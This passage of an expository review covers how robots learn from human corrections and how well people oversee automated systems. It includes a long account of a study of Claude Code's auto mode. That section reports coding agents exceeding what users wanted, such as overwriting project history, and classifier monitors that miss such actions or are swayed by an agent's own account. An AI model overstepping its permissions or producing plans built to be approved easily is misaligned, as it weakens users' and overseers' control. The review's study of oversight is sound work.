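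1. An operator steers the arm by remote control to produce about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on them learns to recognise a finished task and gives the reward, and it is usually right more than 95% of the time.
2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. These recordings go into a store of human data.
3. The robot starts to practise. It gets a reward when the classifier recognises success and nothing before that.
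4. The operator watches with a 3D mouse in hand and takes over when the robot gets stuck or is about to reach a state it cannot recover from. This can happen several times in one attempt.
5. The operator's actions go into both the store of human data and the store of practice data. The robot's own actions go only into the practice data.
6. Each training step draws half its examples from each store and updates the policy.
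7. The operator intervenes less as the robot improves, and stops when it no longer needs help.

The fifth and sixth steps give corrections extra weight. If the human store holds 4,000 moments and the practice store 20,000, training uses each correction six times as often as one of the robot's own actions. But the system estimates how likely each action is to lead to the reward, so it can drop a human habit that works badly instead of imitating it.

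Luo and colleagues advise operators against long takeovers that finish the task, especially early on, because the system would then credit the robot's poor position before the takeover with a success that the person achieved. In their experience, the robot learns faster when operators make specific corrections and let it explore in between.

#### How much the corrections add

The robot learned most of the tasks in 1 to 2.5 hours and then succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each. The training time includes resets and pauses, and an operator has to be present throughout. For comparison, the researchers trained a policy by HG-DAgger with the same number of episodes and a similar number of interventions. Some of the results:

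| Task | Training time | Copying corrections (HG-DAgger) | HIL-SERL | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 100% | 6.7 s v 3.3 s |
| Clipping in a cable | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s v 4.2 s |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s v 4.8 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard, two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s v 8.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt, two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s v 7.2 s |

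The imitation baseline had an average success rate of 49.7% across all the tasks. For two of them, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, it learned from demonstrations without corrections because a person can hardly correct such fast movements. Even after a hundred successes in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, which would matter on a production line.

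HIL-SERL also completed tasks faster than the policies that copied people. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so a quick success is worth more than a slow one. With a hypothetical discount of 2% a step, finishing after 50 steps is worth 0.36 of the full reward, and finishing after 100 steps is worth 0.13. Training a policy to copy people doesn't reward it for finishing faster than they do.

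Because both methods had about the same human data, the gap between them measures what the robot gained from its own practice and the success classifier. To measure what the person contributed, Luo and colleagues removed the human input in stages on three tasks:

| What the robot learned from | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Practice and 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% | 100% |
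| Human data only | 29% | 41% | 46% |
| Full system | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without human data, the robot never learned to succeed, probably because it got no reward until it completed the task, and random movements almost never completed it. Ten times the usual number of demonstrations was enough for flipping but not for the dashboard, where two arms have to grip, lift and align several pins together. On the memory card and the dashboard, neither practicing with demonstrations nor copying corrections worked nearly as well as the full system.

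This is strong evidence that corrections can make a hard task learnable, at least when a skilled operator trains one arm for one task. It is weaker evidence about the general speed of learning, because a robot that failed after a fixed amount of practice might still succeed with more. Where demonstrations were enough, as with flipping, corrections did not help.

### Fewer interventions from round to round

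A robot that learns from corrections should need fewer of them over time. With HIL-SERL, the share of time under human control fell to zero by the end of training, while with HG-DAgger it did not fall consistently.

Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, measured the same thing over three rounds of deployment, retraining the system after the first two. Their robots started with 50 demonstrations of each of four tasks: pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug on a holder, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. A failure detector compared each attempt with the demonstrations and called a person when the attempt strayed too far from all of them.

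Before the person took over, the robot moved back to where it had been before things went wrong, and the person restored the scene to match. This addresses the case of the spilled marbles, because a robot learns little from watching someone struggle with a mess that no policy could repair but can learn a good deal from seeing the right movement just before the spill. When the researchers left out this rewinding, the robots improved noticeably less.

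Over the three rounds, ARMADA's success rate rose by about 26 percentage points, more than four times the gain of Sirius, an earlier method in which a person watches constantly. ARMADA's intervention rate fell by 23.3 points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. But it needed more intervention than Sirius in the first round because of the rewinding, so its larger drop is weaker evidence than it would be if both had started at the same rate.

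After retraining, the policy still often misjudged how far a mug had turned or how deeply the gripper held a cup. Yu and colleagues argue that corrections cannot completely fix such errors. A correction pairs what the robot saw with what it should have done, and if two positions of the mug look the same to the robot, the corrections for them will contradict each other. A better camera angle would probably help more than another round of corrections.

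### How good the corrections are

DAgger's theory and many robot learning methods treat the person's action as correct. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this assumption with eight people experienced in operating robots remotely. Each person supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned with HIL-SERL, for a total of 24 training runs. The researchers had also trained a highly successful reference policy for each task, which they used to estimate how many steps the arm was from the goal at any moment.

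People tended to take over when the robot had made little or no progress over the preceding steps, rather than at its worst individual actions. By the reference policy's estimate, the robot's actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times. A simple rule that predicts a takeover when progress stalls caught 61% of the real ones, but only 17.5% of its predictions were right, compared with 8.4% for random guessing at the right frequency. Stalled progress is the best sign known, but most stalls passed without anyone stepping in.

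The corrections were also rougher than expected:

- The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.
- After the average corrective action, the arm needed 3.2 times as many steps to finish as after the best one. For actions in ordinary demonstrations the figure was 1.9.
- In 30% of takeovers, the arm ended up further from the goal than it had started.

These figures may understate how well people correct a robot. They are scored by a trained policy, which can penalize a sound human approach that differs from its own. If the robot grips an object from the right and the person prefers the left, moving round to the left lowers the score. The participants also relied on two camera views on a screen and could not rotate the gripper, so a person beside a real arm may do better. Even so, the result is plausible, because a person who takes over must act quickly from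 an awkward position they did not choose.

Rough corrections can still be useful if the robot treats them as suggestions. Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to the estimated value of actions that a person took, so that the robot tries them more often. As interventions become rare, the bonus fades and the robot relies on the task reward alone.

The bonus must apply only to the corrections. Reinforcement learning passes value backwards, from a good outcome to the steps that led to it. If the bonus spread this way, the robot would learn that getting stuck is valuable, because a person then intervenes and the bonus follows. Q-OIL therefore keeps two value estimates, one with the bonus and one without, and uses only the one without to pass value back to earlier steps. With a single estimate, performance fell as the bonus grew.

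In tests on a real arm, Q-OIL had success rates 10 to 50 percentage points higher than the alternatives and needed almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all of these tasks, so the result may depend on that person's habits. HIL-SERL failed to learn within the short training budgets, which were 8,000 and 12,000 steps on the two simulated tasks with human supervisors. Teegavarapu and colleagues ran HIL-SERL themselves, and it might have done better with more training.

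In tests with a simulated supervisor, methods that simply copy the corrections did about as well as the others when the supervisor was perfect. The advantage of Q-OIL grew as the supervisor got worse. How a robot should learn from a person therefore depends on how good that person's corrections are, which a developer can measure on a sample before choosing a method.

### Correcting before or after the mistake

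If people wait until the robot is stuck, their corrections mostly show how to get out of trouble. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to get corrections earlier. Their operators wore a headset that drew the next 1.5 seconds of the robot's planned path in the air and updated it every half second, so they could take over before a bad movement began.

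The researchers trained policies to copy either early corrections, made with the headset, or late ones, made without it. They then counted needless recovery movements, such as a robot backing away to try again when nothing had gone wrong. They tested twelve combinations of task and number of demonstrations, with ten successful attempts in each. Policies trained on late corrections made 214 needless recovery movements (1.8 per attempt), while those trained on early corrections made 21 (fewer than 0.2 per attempt). Policies trained on many recoveries seem to learn recovery as part of the task.

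Cleaner movement did not reliably mean more success. The table gives success rates over 25 attempts, after training on five episodes with corrections. In the mixed condition, two of the five episodes had early corrections and three had late ones.

| Task | Copying: late | Copying: early | Copying: mixed | Preference: late | Preference: early | Preference: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a banana | 56% | 56% | 60% | 48% | 56% | 16% |
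| Folding a towel | 48% | 40% | 52% | 36% | 68% | 20% |
| Cooking a carrot | 24% | 28% | 36% | 24% | 52% | 0% |
| Putting a lemon in a drawer | 20% | 36% | 60% | 16% | 40% | 12% |

In the copying columns, early corrections did better than late ones on two tasks, worse on one and the same on the other. Each of the 25 attempts is worth 4 percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. The mixture did best on all four tasks, which makes sense in light of DAgger, because the robot will still make mistakes and needs some examples of how to recover from them.

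The last three columns show preference learning, which also uses the movement that the operator rejected. While the operator steers, the robot keeps calculating what it would have done. The system pairs each of these plans with what the operator did from the same position, and trains the policy to favour the operator's version. With this method, early corrections helped on every task. A plausible reason is that an early pair contrasts a bad plan with a good one while the mistake can still be avoided, whereas a late pair often contrasts two ways of recovering from it.

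The collapse of preference learning on the mixture is hard to explain, because the same recordings gave better results separately. The collapse suggests that the training is fragile and that the gain from early correction may not carry over to other set-ups. The main result of Jiang and colleagues also combines two changes. Their policy used early corrections with preference learning and had an average success rate of 70.3%, while HG-DAgger copied late corrections and averaged 44.0%.

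### Each further correction adds less

Corrections have diminishing returns, and *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly these set in. A robot arm learned to plug in Ethernet, USB, SATA and charger connectors. The researchers trained a large pretrained policy on 50 demonstrations of each task, then froze it. An operator supervised further attempts and took over for a total of two to five seconds in each. A smaller model learned from these takeovers to score possible movements, and during later attempts it nudged the frozen policy towards higher-scoring movements.

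| Episodes with interventions, per task | Success rate | Gain from the last ten | Share of remaining failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | | |
| 10 | 78.5% | 9.5 points | 31% |
| 20 | 83.5% | 5 points | 23% |
| 30 | 87% | 3.5 points | 21% |
| 40 | 89% | 2 points | 15% |
| 50 | 90.5% | 1.5 points | 14% |

The gains shrink partly because fewer failures remain, but later corrections also remove a smaller share of those failures, as the last column shows. A likely reason is that common mistakes appear in the first few episodes, while rare ones take many more to appear. Each rate comes from 200 attempts, so the margin of error is about 4 points at the bottom of the table. The last two gains could therefore be due to chance, although the steady pattern makes it unlikely that the overall trend is.

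Whether another ten episodes are worthwhile depends on how often the robot will do the task. Suppose ten episodes take an operator 20 minutes, including resets, and each failed insertion takes a minute to fix. The first ten episodes save those 20 minutes after about 210 insertions, and the last ten after about 1,330. A factory would reach either number quickly, but a household might never reach the second.

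The direction of the corrections matters. When Tang and colleagues randomly swapped which movement in a pair was labelled as better, the success rate was 63.5%, compared with 90.5% with correct labels. The policy without any help succeeded 69% of the time, but the gap between 63.5% and 69% is small enough to be chance. Copying the interventions and retraining the whole policy reached 84.5%, so most of the improvement came from the human data, and learning from the labelled pairs added perhaps 6 points. None of the rival methods learned from 50 further ordinary demonstrations, so the results don't show whether interventions are better than the same amount of extra teaching.

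### Feedback from brain signals

To take over, a person needs a free hand and enough skill to steer the robot, so some researchers have looked for feedback that is easier to give. When people see a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response, the error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can detect.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) used these signals to train a simulated robot arm to move an object past obstacles. A decoder estimated the probability *p* that an observer would see the robot's latest action as an error. At each step, the system added α × (0.5 − *p*) to the robot's ordinary reward, where α set the weight of the signal. An apparent error therefore lowered the reward, and an apparently good action raised it.

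| Weight α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 22% | 33% | 30% | 37% | 26% | 14% |

The signal helped at low weights but was harmful at the highest. Kim and colleagues suggest that a large weight amplifies the noise in the signal and makes the robot too cautious. The robot also had the fewest collisions at a weight of 0.5.

The form of the reward may add to the problem, because a robot that does nothing wrong gets a little reward at every step. Suppose that success gives a reward of 2 and takes 50 steps, that the robot could instead hover safely for 100 steps, and that *p* = 0.4 throughout in both cases. If the per-step reward has a weight of 0.1, the robot gets 2.5 for finishing and 1 for hovering. At a weight of 0.5, it gets 4.5 for finishing and 5 for hovering, so it learns to hover. The same could happen with any feedback that rewards the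 absence of visible mistakes.

The results had a standard deviation of around 40 points between runs, so the ranking of the weights between 0.1 and 0.3 is not informative. The brain signals came from a public set of recordings of twelve people who had watched a different robot, so the experiment tests how a learning algorithm performs with signals of this quality. Live feedback from someone watching the arm might be better or worse.

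### Automating the intervention

A person who corrects a robot has to notice the problem, decide to step in, and show a better movement. Software can already do part of each of these tasks.

ARMADA's detector takes over the noticing. Averaged over its four tasks, the detector's accuracy was nearly 95%, where accuracy is the mean of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it left alone. The two shares differ a good deal between tasks:

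| Task | Failures caught | Successes interrupted by a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Pouring marbles | 98% | 9% |
| Hanging a mug | 78% | 18% |

Suppose the robot tries to hang 100 mugs and would succeed with 60 on its own. The detector catches 31 of the 40 failures and interrupts about 11 of the 60 successes, so the person answers 42 calls instead of watching 100 attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95% and the detector stays the same, it catches 4 failures and interrupts 17 successes, so four in five calls are unnecessary. ARMADA recalibrates its detector in each round, which may prevent some of these unnecessary calls.

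A false alarm adds time more than it lowers the success rate, because the robot rewinds and a person helps it finish. A late alarm can be worse. The detector reacts only after the robot has left the usual path, and Yu and colleagues report cases in which it flagged an early failure only several steps later. People still have to correct the robot and reset the scene.

Teegavarapu and colleagues automated the corrections too, in simulation, to compare learning methods without recruiting people for every test. Their artificial supervisor steps in when progress stalls and follows a partly trained policy that succeeds 50% to 70% of the time, about as often as the people in their study. Six learning methods ranked in the same order with this supervisor as with human ones, which was not true of two other kinds of artificial supervisor. The supervisor is useful for research but cannot teach a robot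 a new task, because someone must first train its policy on that task.

In PreferenceFlow, people supply examples, and a scoring model then makes the corrections. It adjusts every movement, including those that were already right, so it could cause failures as well as prevent them. Tang and colleagues therefore trained it not to interfere when a movement is close to an expert's. Without this part of the training, the success rate fell from 90.5% to 5% with corrections of the same strength. Weakening the corrections until the robot moved stably raised the rate only to 74.5%.

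The review formula from earlier gives a rough estimate of how many of the frozen policy's failures the corrected policy fixes. The frozen policy failed in 31% of attempts and the corrected one in 9.5%. If the corrections turned no successes into failures, they fixed 69% of the failures. If they turned 5% of the successes into failures, they must have fixed about 80%. Running both policies from the same starting positions would help separate the two effects.

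## How well people supervise a machine that is usually right

After a robot has learned from corrections, a company may keep someone at the screen to catch the few mistakes it still makes. That person has a harder job than the operator who trained the robot, because they may have to notice an error in time after hours without one.

Bainbridge (1983) wrote in *Ironies of Automation*, about chemical plants and similar industries, that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Engineers automate a process because a computer does it better than the operator, and then they ask the operator to check the computer. The operator cannot follow its decisions in real time. If people's judgement was not good enough for the task in the first place, the operator also has no sound basis for choosing which decisions to accept.

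### Rare errors

Bainbridge relied on experiments from around 1950 in which the psychologist Norman Mackworth showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Psychologists call this decline in attention the vigilance decrement, and Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, trace it to Mackworth's clock task, in which people watched a clock hand for rare irregular movements. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem because, as Bainbridge noted, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

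Someone who misses more errors may be seeing less, or may want more evidence before raising an alarm. Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose every action looks suspicious to a reviewer to some degree, and the scores of right actions follow a bell curve. The scores of wrong actions follow the same curve, shifted up by two standard deviations. The reviewer blocks every action above a cut-off. If *e* is the machine's error rate and a missed error does *k* times as much harm as blocking a right action, the best cut-off, in standard deviations above the average right action, is

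cut-off = 1 + ½ ln((1 − *e*)/(*ke*))

| Machine's error rate | Harm of a miss (*k*) | Cut-off | Wrong actions caught | Right actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.7 | 62% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 1 | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 100 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |

The reviewer can tell right from wrong equally well in every row. When only 1% of actions are wrong and all mistakes count the same, the reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by letting nine out of ten errors through. To catch 84% of the errors, they would have to block about 158 right actions in every thousand to stop 8 wrong ones, and few workplaces would accept that. So a low detection rate doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer is lazy. Real reviewers probably also get worse at spotting errors as they tire, and psychologists still disagree about how much each effect contributes to missed errors.

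### Growing trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine did not report it, or to follow the machine's wrong instruction. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) mentions flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made both mistakes.

A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

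| Readers | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison is between good and bad advice, so the first column already includes any help from the good advice. Most hospitals would also reject a product that is wrong in 12 cases out of 40. A more accurate one would mislead its readers less often, but they might find each error harder to catch.

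Automation bias can also occur with a system that helps overall. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior physicians used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to classify deposits in neck arteries from written scan reports. With the model's help, their most common error, classifying type VI deposits as type IV–V, fell from 88 cases to 21. But 33 of their 800 readings were right without the model and wrong with it. In 12 of those 33, they made the opposite error, classifying type IV–V as type VI.

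### Fading skill

Experienced operators bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones make it swing above and below the target. By the phase margin formula, a gain that is too high for the delay produces the same swings. According to Bainbridge, physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how hard and when to act. An operator who has only watched for years may therefore be inexperienced again when they have to take over. Operators also tend to have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

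A person taking over also needs to know what the process is doing. Bainbridge reports that manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves no time for that. She also worried that the first people to monitor an automated plant had learned to run it by hand, while their successors would not have that experience.

The evidence that AI tools cause similar losses is still thin. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects warnings of lost skill and weaker critical thinking from several fields. One study it cites found reduced connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that those people would miss an error in an agent's work.

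### More automation, worse recovery

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and others pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a machine as more automated if it did more of the work in a step, or if it chose actions as well as analysing information. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and a measure, which is +1 if every increase in automation raised the measure and −1 if every increase lowered it.

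| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and people do the task by hand | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

People performed better with more automation until it failed, and then they performed worse. The drop was steepest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 when it failed, although the second figure rests on only two experiments. Onnasch and others think that people who choose actions themselves stay better informed. Where it matters that people can take over, they recommend leaving them some role in choosing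 and carrying out actions.

The correlations show the direction of the effects but not their size, so they are not enough to decide how much to automate. Suppose more automation cuts routine errors from 5 to 2 per thousand tasks but raises the chance that the operator fails to recover from a breakdown from 20% to 60%. With one breakdown per thousand tasks, and a failed recovery as harmful as one routine error, total harm falls from the equivalent of 5.2 routine errors to 2.6. If a failed recovery is ten times as harmful, the total rises from 7 to 8.

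Most of the participants were students working on simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results like these can predict how people perform in a complex workplace, where events are much harder to foresee. Evidence from cars is also mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more often when the car did part of the driving, and others did not.

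### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Claude Code is an agent made by the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its original set-up, it asks permission before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, a classifier (a separate AI model) reviews the commands instead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

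Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

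The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier alone blocked 800, and the testers alone blocked 6. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is about 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone and 76 points more than the person alone.

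The testers blocked only 5.2% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 14.6% of those it caught. If the testers and the classifier had made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits the laboratory work on vigilance, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach the fiftieth, which could explain part of the decline. Even at the early rate of 17%, testers would have caught only about 20 of the commands that the classifier missed, which would have added about 2 points.

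#### What the experiment leaves out

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default on most of its plans. It says that auto mode users on business plans ship about 25% more code changes, so it has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The testers' own projects were not at risk. A developer whose command could delete a customer database would probably read more carefully, though they might also be more absorbed in the work.

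The results cover only dangerous commands. Whether a check helps also depends on how often it blocks safe ones (its false-override rate), which Anthropic does not report for the testers. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents.

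Suppose 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous. On these figures, the classifier would catch about 9 of them and block about 40 safe ones. People would catch 1 or 2 and refuse about 300 safe ones. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different groups and different versions of the classifier, and because some of the 300 refusals would be for good reasons, such as a change of mind. Still, the classifier does not seem to catch more dangerous commands simply by blocking more commands.

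The classifier did less well on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says that auto mode should not replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

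Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had already flagged and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Another AI model graded the harm. Users chose the mode themselves, and if they kept manual approval for riskier work, that could explain some or all of the difference.

#### Plans and single prompts

Users refuse 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they are not generally passive. The low refusal rate for prompts is reasonable because most single commands are safe. A plan also gives users more to judge. For example, a developer may know that a colleague is about to replace the module the agent wants to rewrite, but a single command seldom lets them use such knowledge. Users may also reject a plan that contains no error because they prefer another approach.

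People also find the prompts annoying enough to turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. A strict approval step may therefore leave many users less protected than a milder one.

Reading an agent's plan carefully is not enough if the agent then does something else. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A reviewer who relies on the plan and the tests would miss a dangerous command that is not in the plan.

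### A heart-sound aid that stopped working

In Anthropic's test, the dangerous commands came without warning. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, instead tested whether doctors notice when an aid gets worse step by step. The paper calls its 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. They listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, and an AI system gave its own classification of each recording. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

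In fact they had set its answers by hand. It was right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and it was always wrong in the last ten. In those ten, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign that something was broken.

The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to see the AI's answer first. The other half had to classify the recording themselves, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Having people answer first is a cognitive forcing technique, which makes them think for themselves before they see the advice.

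| | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 90% | 0% |
| Participants right, with the AI | 81.5% | 58.3% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.40 | 3.03 |
| Confidence in their own answer, out of 5 | 3.39 | 3.04 |

In the first block, participants using the AI did worse than the AI alone. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI alone but worse than participants working without it. They overrode some of the AI's errors, but the hospital would have done better without it.

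Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 people mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

#### Why judging first did not help

Schlicker and colleagues expected participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer to resist its bad advice better than those who saw it first. In the last block, the participants who judged first did worse, getting 52.1% right against 64.6%. Their own first answers had not become less accurate over the four blocks, so they must have given up right answers. When there are only two options and the AI is always wrong, every switch to its answer replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

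The researchers tentatively suggest that participants blamed themselves for the disagreements. Their confidence in their first answers fell before their trust in the AI did, perhaps because they had heard that it was 96% accurate. Judging first gives people an opinion to compare with the AI's, but it does not show them which of the two is wrong.

Ten recordings are also too few to tell whether the AI is working properly. Suppose a participant is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They would disagree with an AI that is 96% accurate on about 27% of recordings, and with one that is right half the time on 50%. In a block of ten, that is an average of 2.7 disagreements compared with 5. But a properly working AI would still produce five or more disagreements in about one block in ten, so a participant might reasonably attribute the third block to bad luck. A hospital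 that tracked a thousand recordings would easily see the change. Schlicker and colleagues similarly propose that hospitals and developers watch for malfunctions across many cases, because the treating doctor is badly placed to do so.

The decline in the study was steeper than most real faults, which should make it easier to notice. But participants had only the recording and a few lines about each patient, and a doctor who can examine the patient might overrule the AI more often. Every participant also saw the blocks in the same order, and the last block combined wrong answers with the mismatched picture, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

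### When a watching person does stop a harm

In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet centre that monitored satellites for signs of missile launches when the system reported five American missiles in flight. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five. He was right; the satellites had probably registered sunlight on high clouds as launches. Petrov knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. He had not had the years of reliable operation that make people stop checking. Others further up the chain of command might also have stopped a launch, so we can't know how much depended on him.

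He reasoned from an idea of how wars begin, which was not built into the satellites. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes a more general case for people like him, arguing that engineers tend to treat variability in human behaviour as a fault to remove, although few of their own safety measures would work without people who adapt.

Such cases are weak evidence of how often people succeed, because prevented disasters attract less attention than those that happen, and nobody counts uneventful shifts. Anthropic's 52 cases are a little more systematic. Some were included because an employee had refused the action at the time, so attentive people do stop harmful commands in real work. The classifier missed about nine of the 52. Anthropic does not report how many of those nine an employee had refused, so we can't tell how much a careful person adds to the classifier in practice.

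### Helping the overseer

Bainbridge argued that because people cannot watch for rare faults, automatic alarms should do it, if necessary with further alarms for when those fail. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. She suggested that operators could keep their skills by running the process by hand for a short time in each shift or practising on a simulator. She thought operators of the most successful automated systems might need the most training, because they get so little practice.

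Mitchell and colleagues extend the list to software agents, in six groups:

- Friction makes the user think at the right moment, for example by recording their own view before they see the agent's, or by answering what evidence would change their mind.
- Decision design saves attention for the choices that need it. The agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the changes together, and software checks whatever needs no judgement.
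- Behavioural monitoring looks for signs that reviewers have stopped reviewing, such as approval times that stay short as the tasks get harder. It includes canaries, which are errors planted to see whether anyone catches them.
- Training covers typical AI errors and regular practice without AI.
- Scheduling means breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts.
- Role design gives the job to someone with the right expertise who does not gain from an approval.

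Their position paper calls for tests of these measures, and the existing evidence is patchy. The heart-sound study tried having people record a view first, without success. An earlier study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such techniques can reduce overreliance on AI, but Mitchell and colleagues note that users may like systems less when this happens. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments on how people check information that an AI has extracted from documents. Both the information people received before the task and the way it appeared during the task significantly changed how well they detected errors. Design clearly matters, but a developer can't tell from that alone which design to choose.

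Having software check actions first has the best support, since the classifier caught far more than the testers did. It also changes what people review. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so the remaining prompts come from sessions in which something may well be wrong. In the signal detection table, increasing the share of wrong actions from 1% to 10% raises the best reviewer's detection rate from 10% to 46%, with no change in ability.

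Canaries, which are deliberately planted errors, might work in the same way, and airports already project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures, because the operator would stop trusting the system. Telling reviewers immediately afterwards that an error was planted might avoid this. Mitchell and colleagues raise a separate concern that employers could use such monitoring data to judge workers' performance.

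Breaks and rotation are a plausible remedy for the fall in testers' detection rate from 17% to 5% over a session, but Anthropic did not test whether rest raises the rate again. Even if it does, the rate would presumably return only to about 17%, which is still low.

#### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine leaves the user to act on what it finds, whereas an agent acts by itself and the user has to keep track of a plan already running. The testers got worse during a session, which is evidence against quick adaptation, but no experiment has yet followed people for years.

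Better explanations and logs help, as Mitchell and colleagues agree, but they may not solve the problem, because people have to read them and a tired reviewer may take a fluent explanation as a reason to approve. Similarly, Anthropic found that its classifier detected harmful actions less well when it could also read the agent's own account of what it was doing.

The last is that better training will make the agents themselves safe enough to need no overseer. Mitchell and colleagues reply that developers often train AI models on people's approvals, and that approvals from tired people may teach a model to produce plans that are easy to approve without careful checking. They describe this as a possible feedback loop and have not measured it. The figures from Claude Code suggest that an approval can be weak evidence of safety. If people approve about 97% of safe commands and, like the testers,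 86% of dangerous ones, an approval is only 1.1 times as likely for a safe command as for a dangerous one.

How far laboratory results like these apply to everyday work is still uncertain. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on the subject consists of general argument or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and researchers have only begun to observe how people oversee AI systems at work.

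## One person helping many machines

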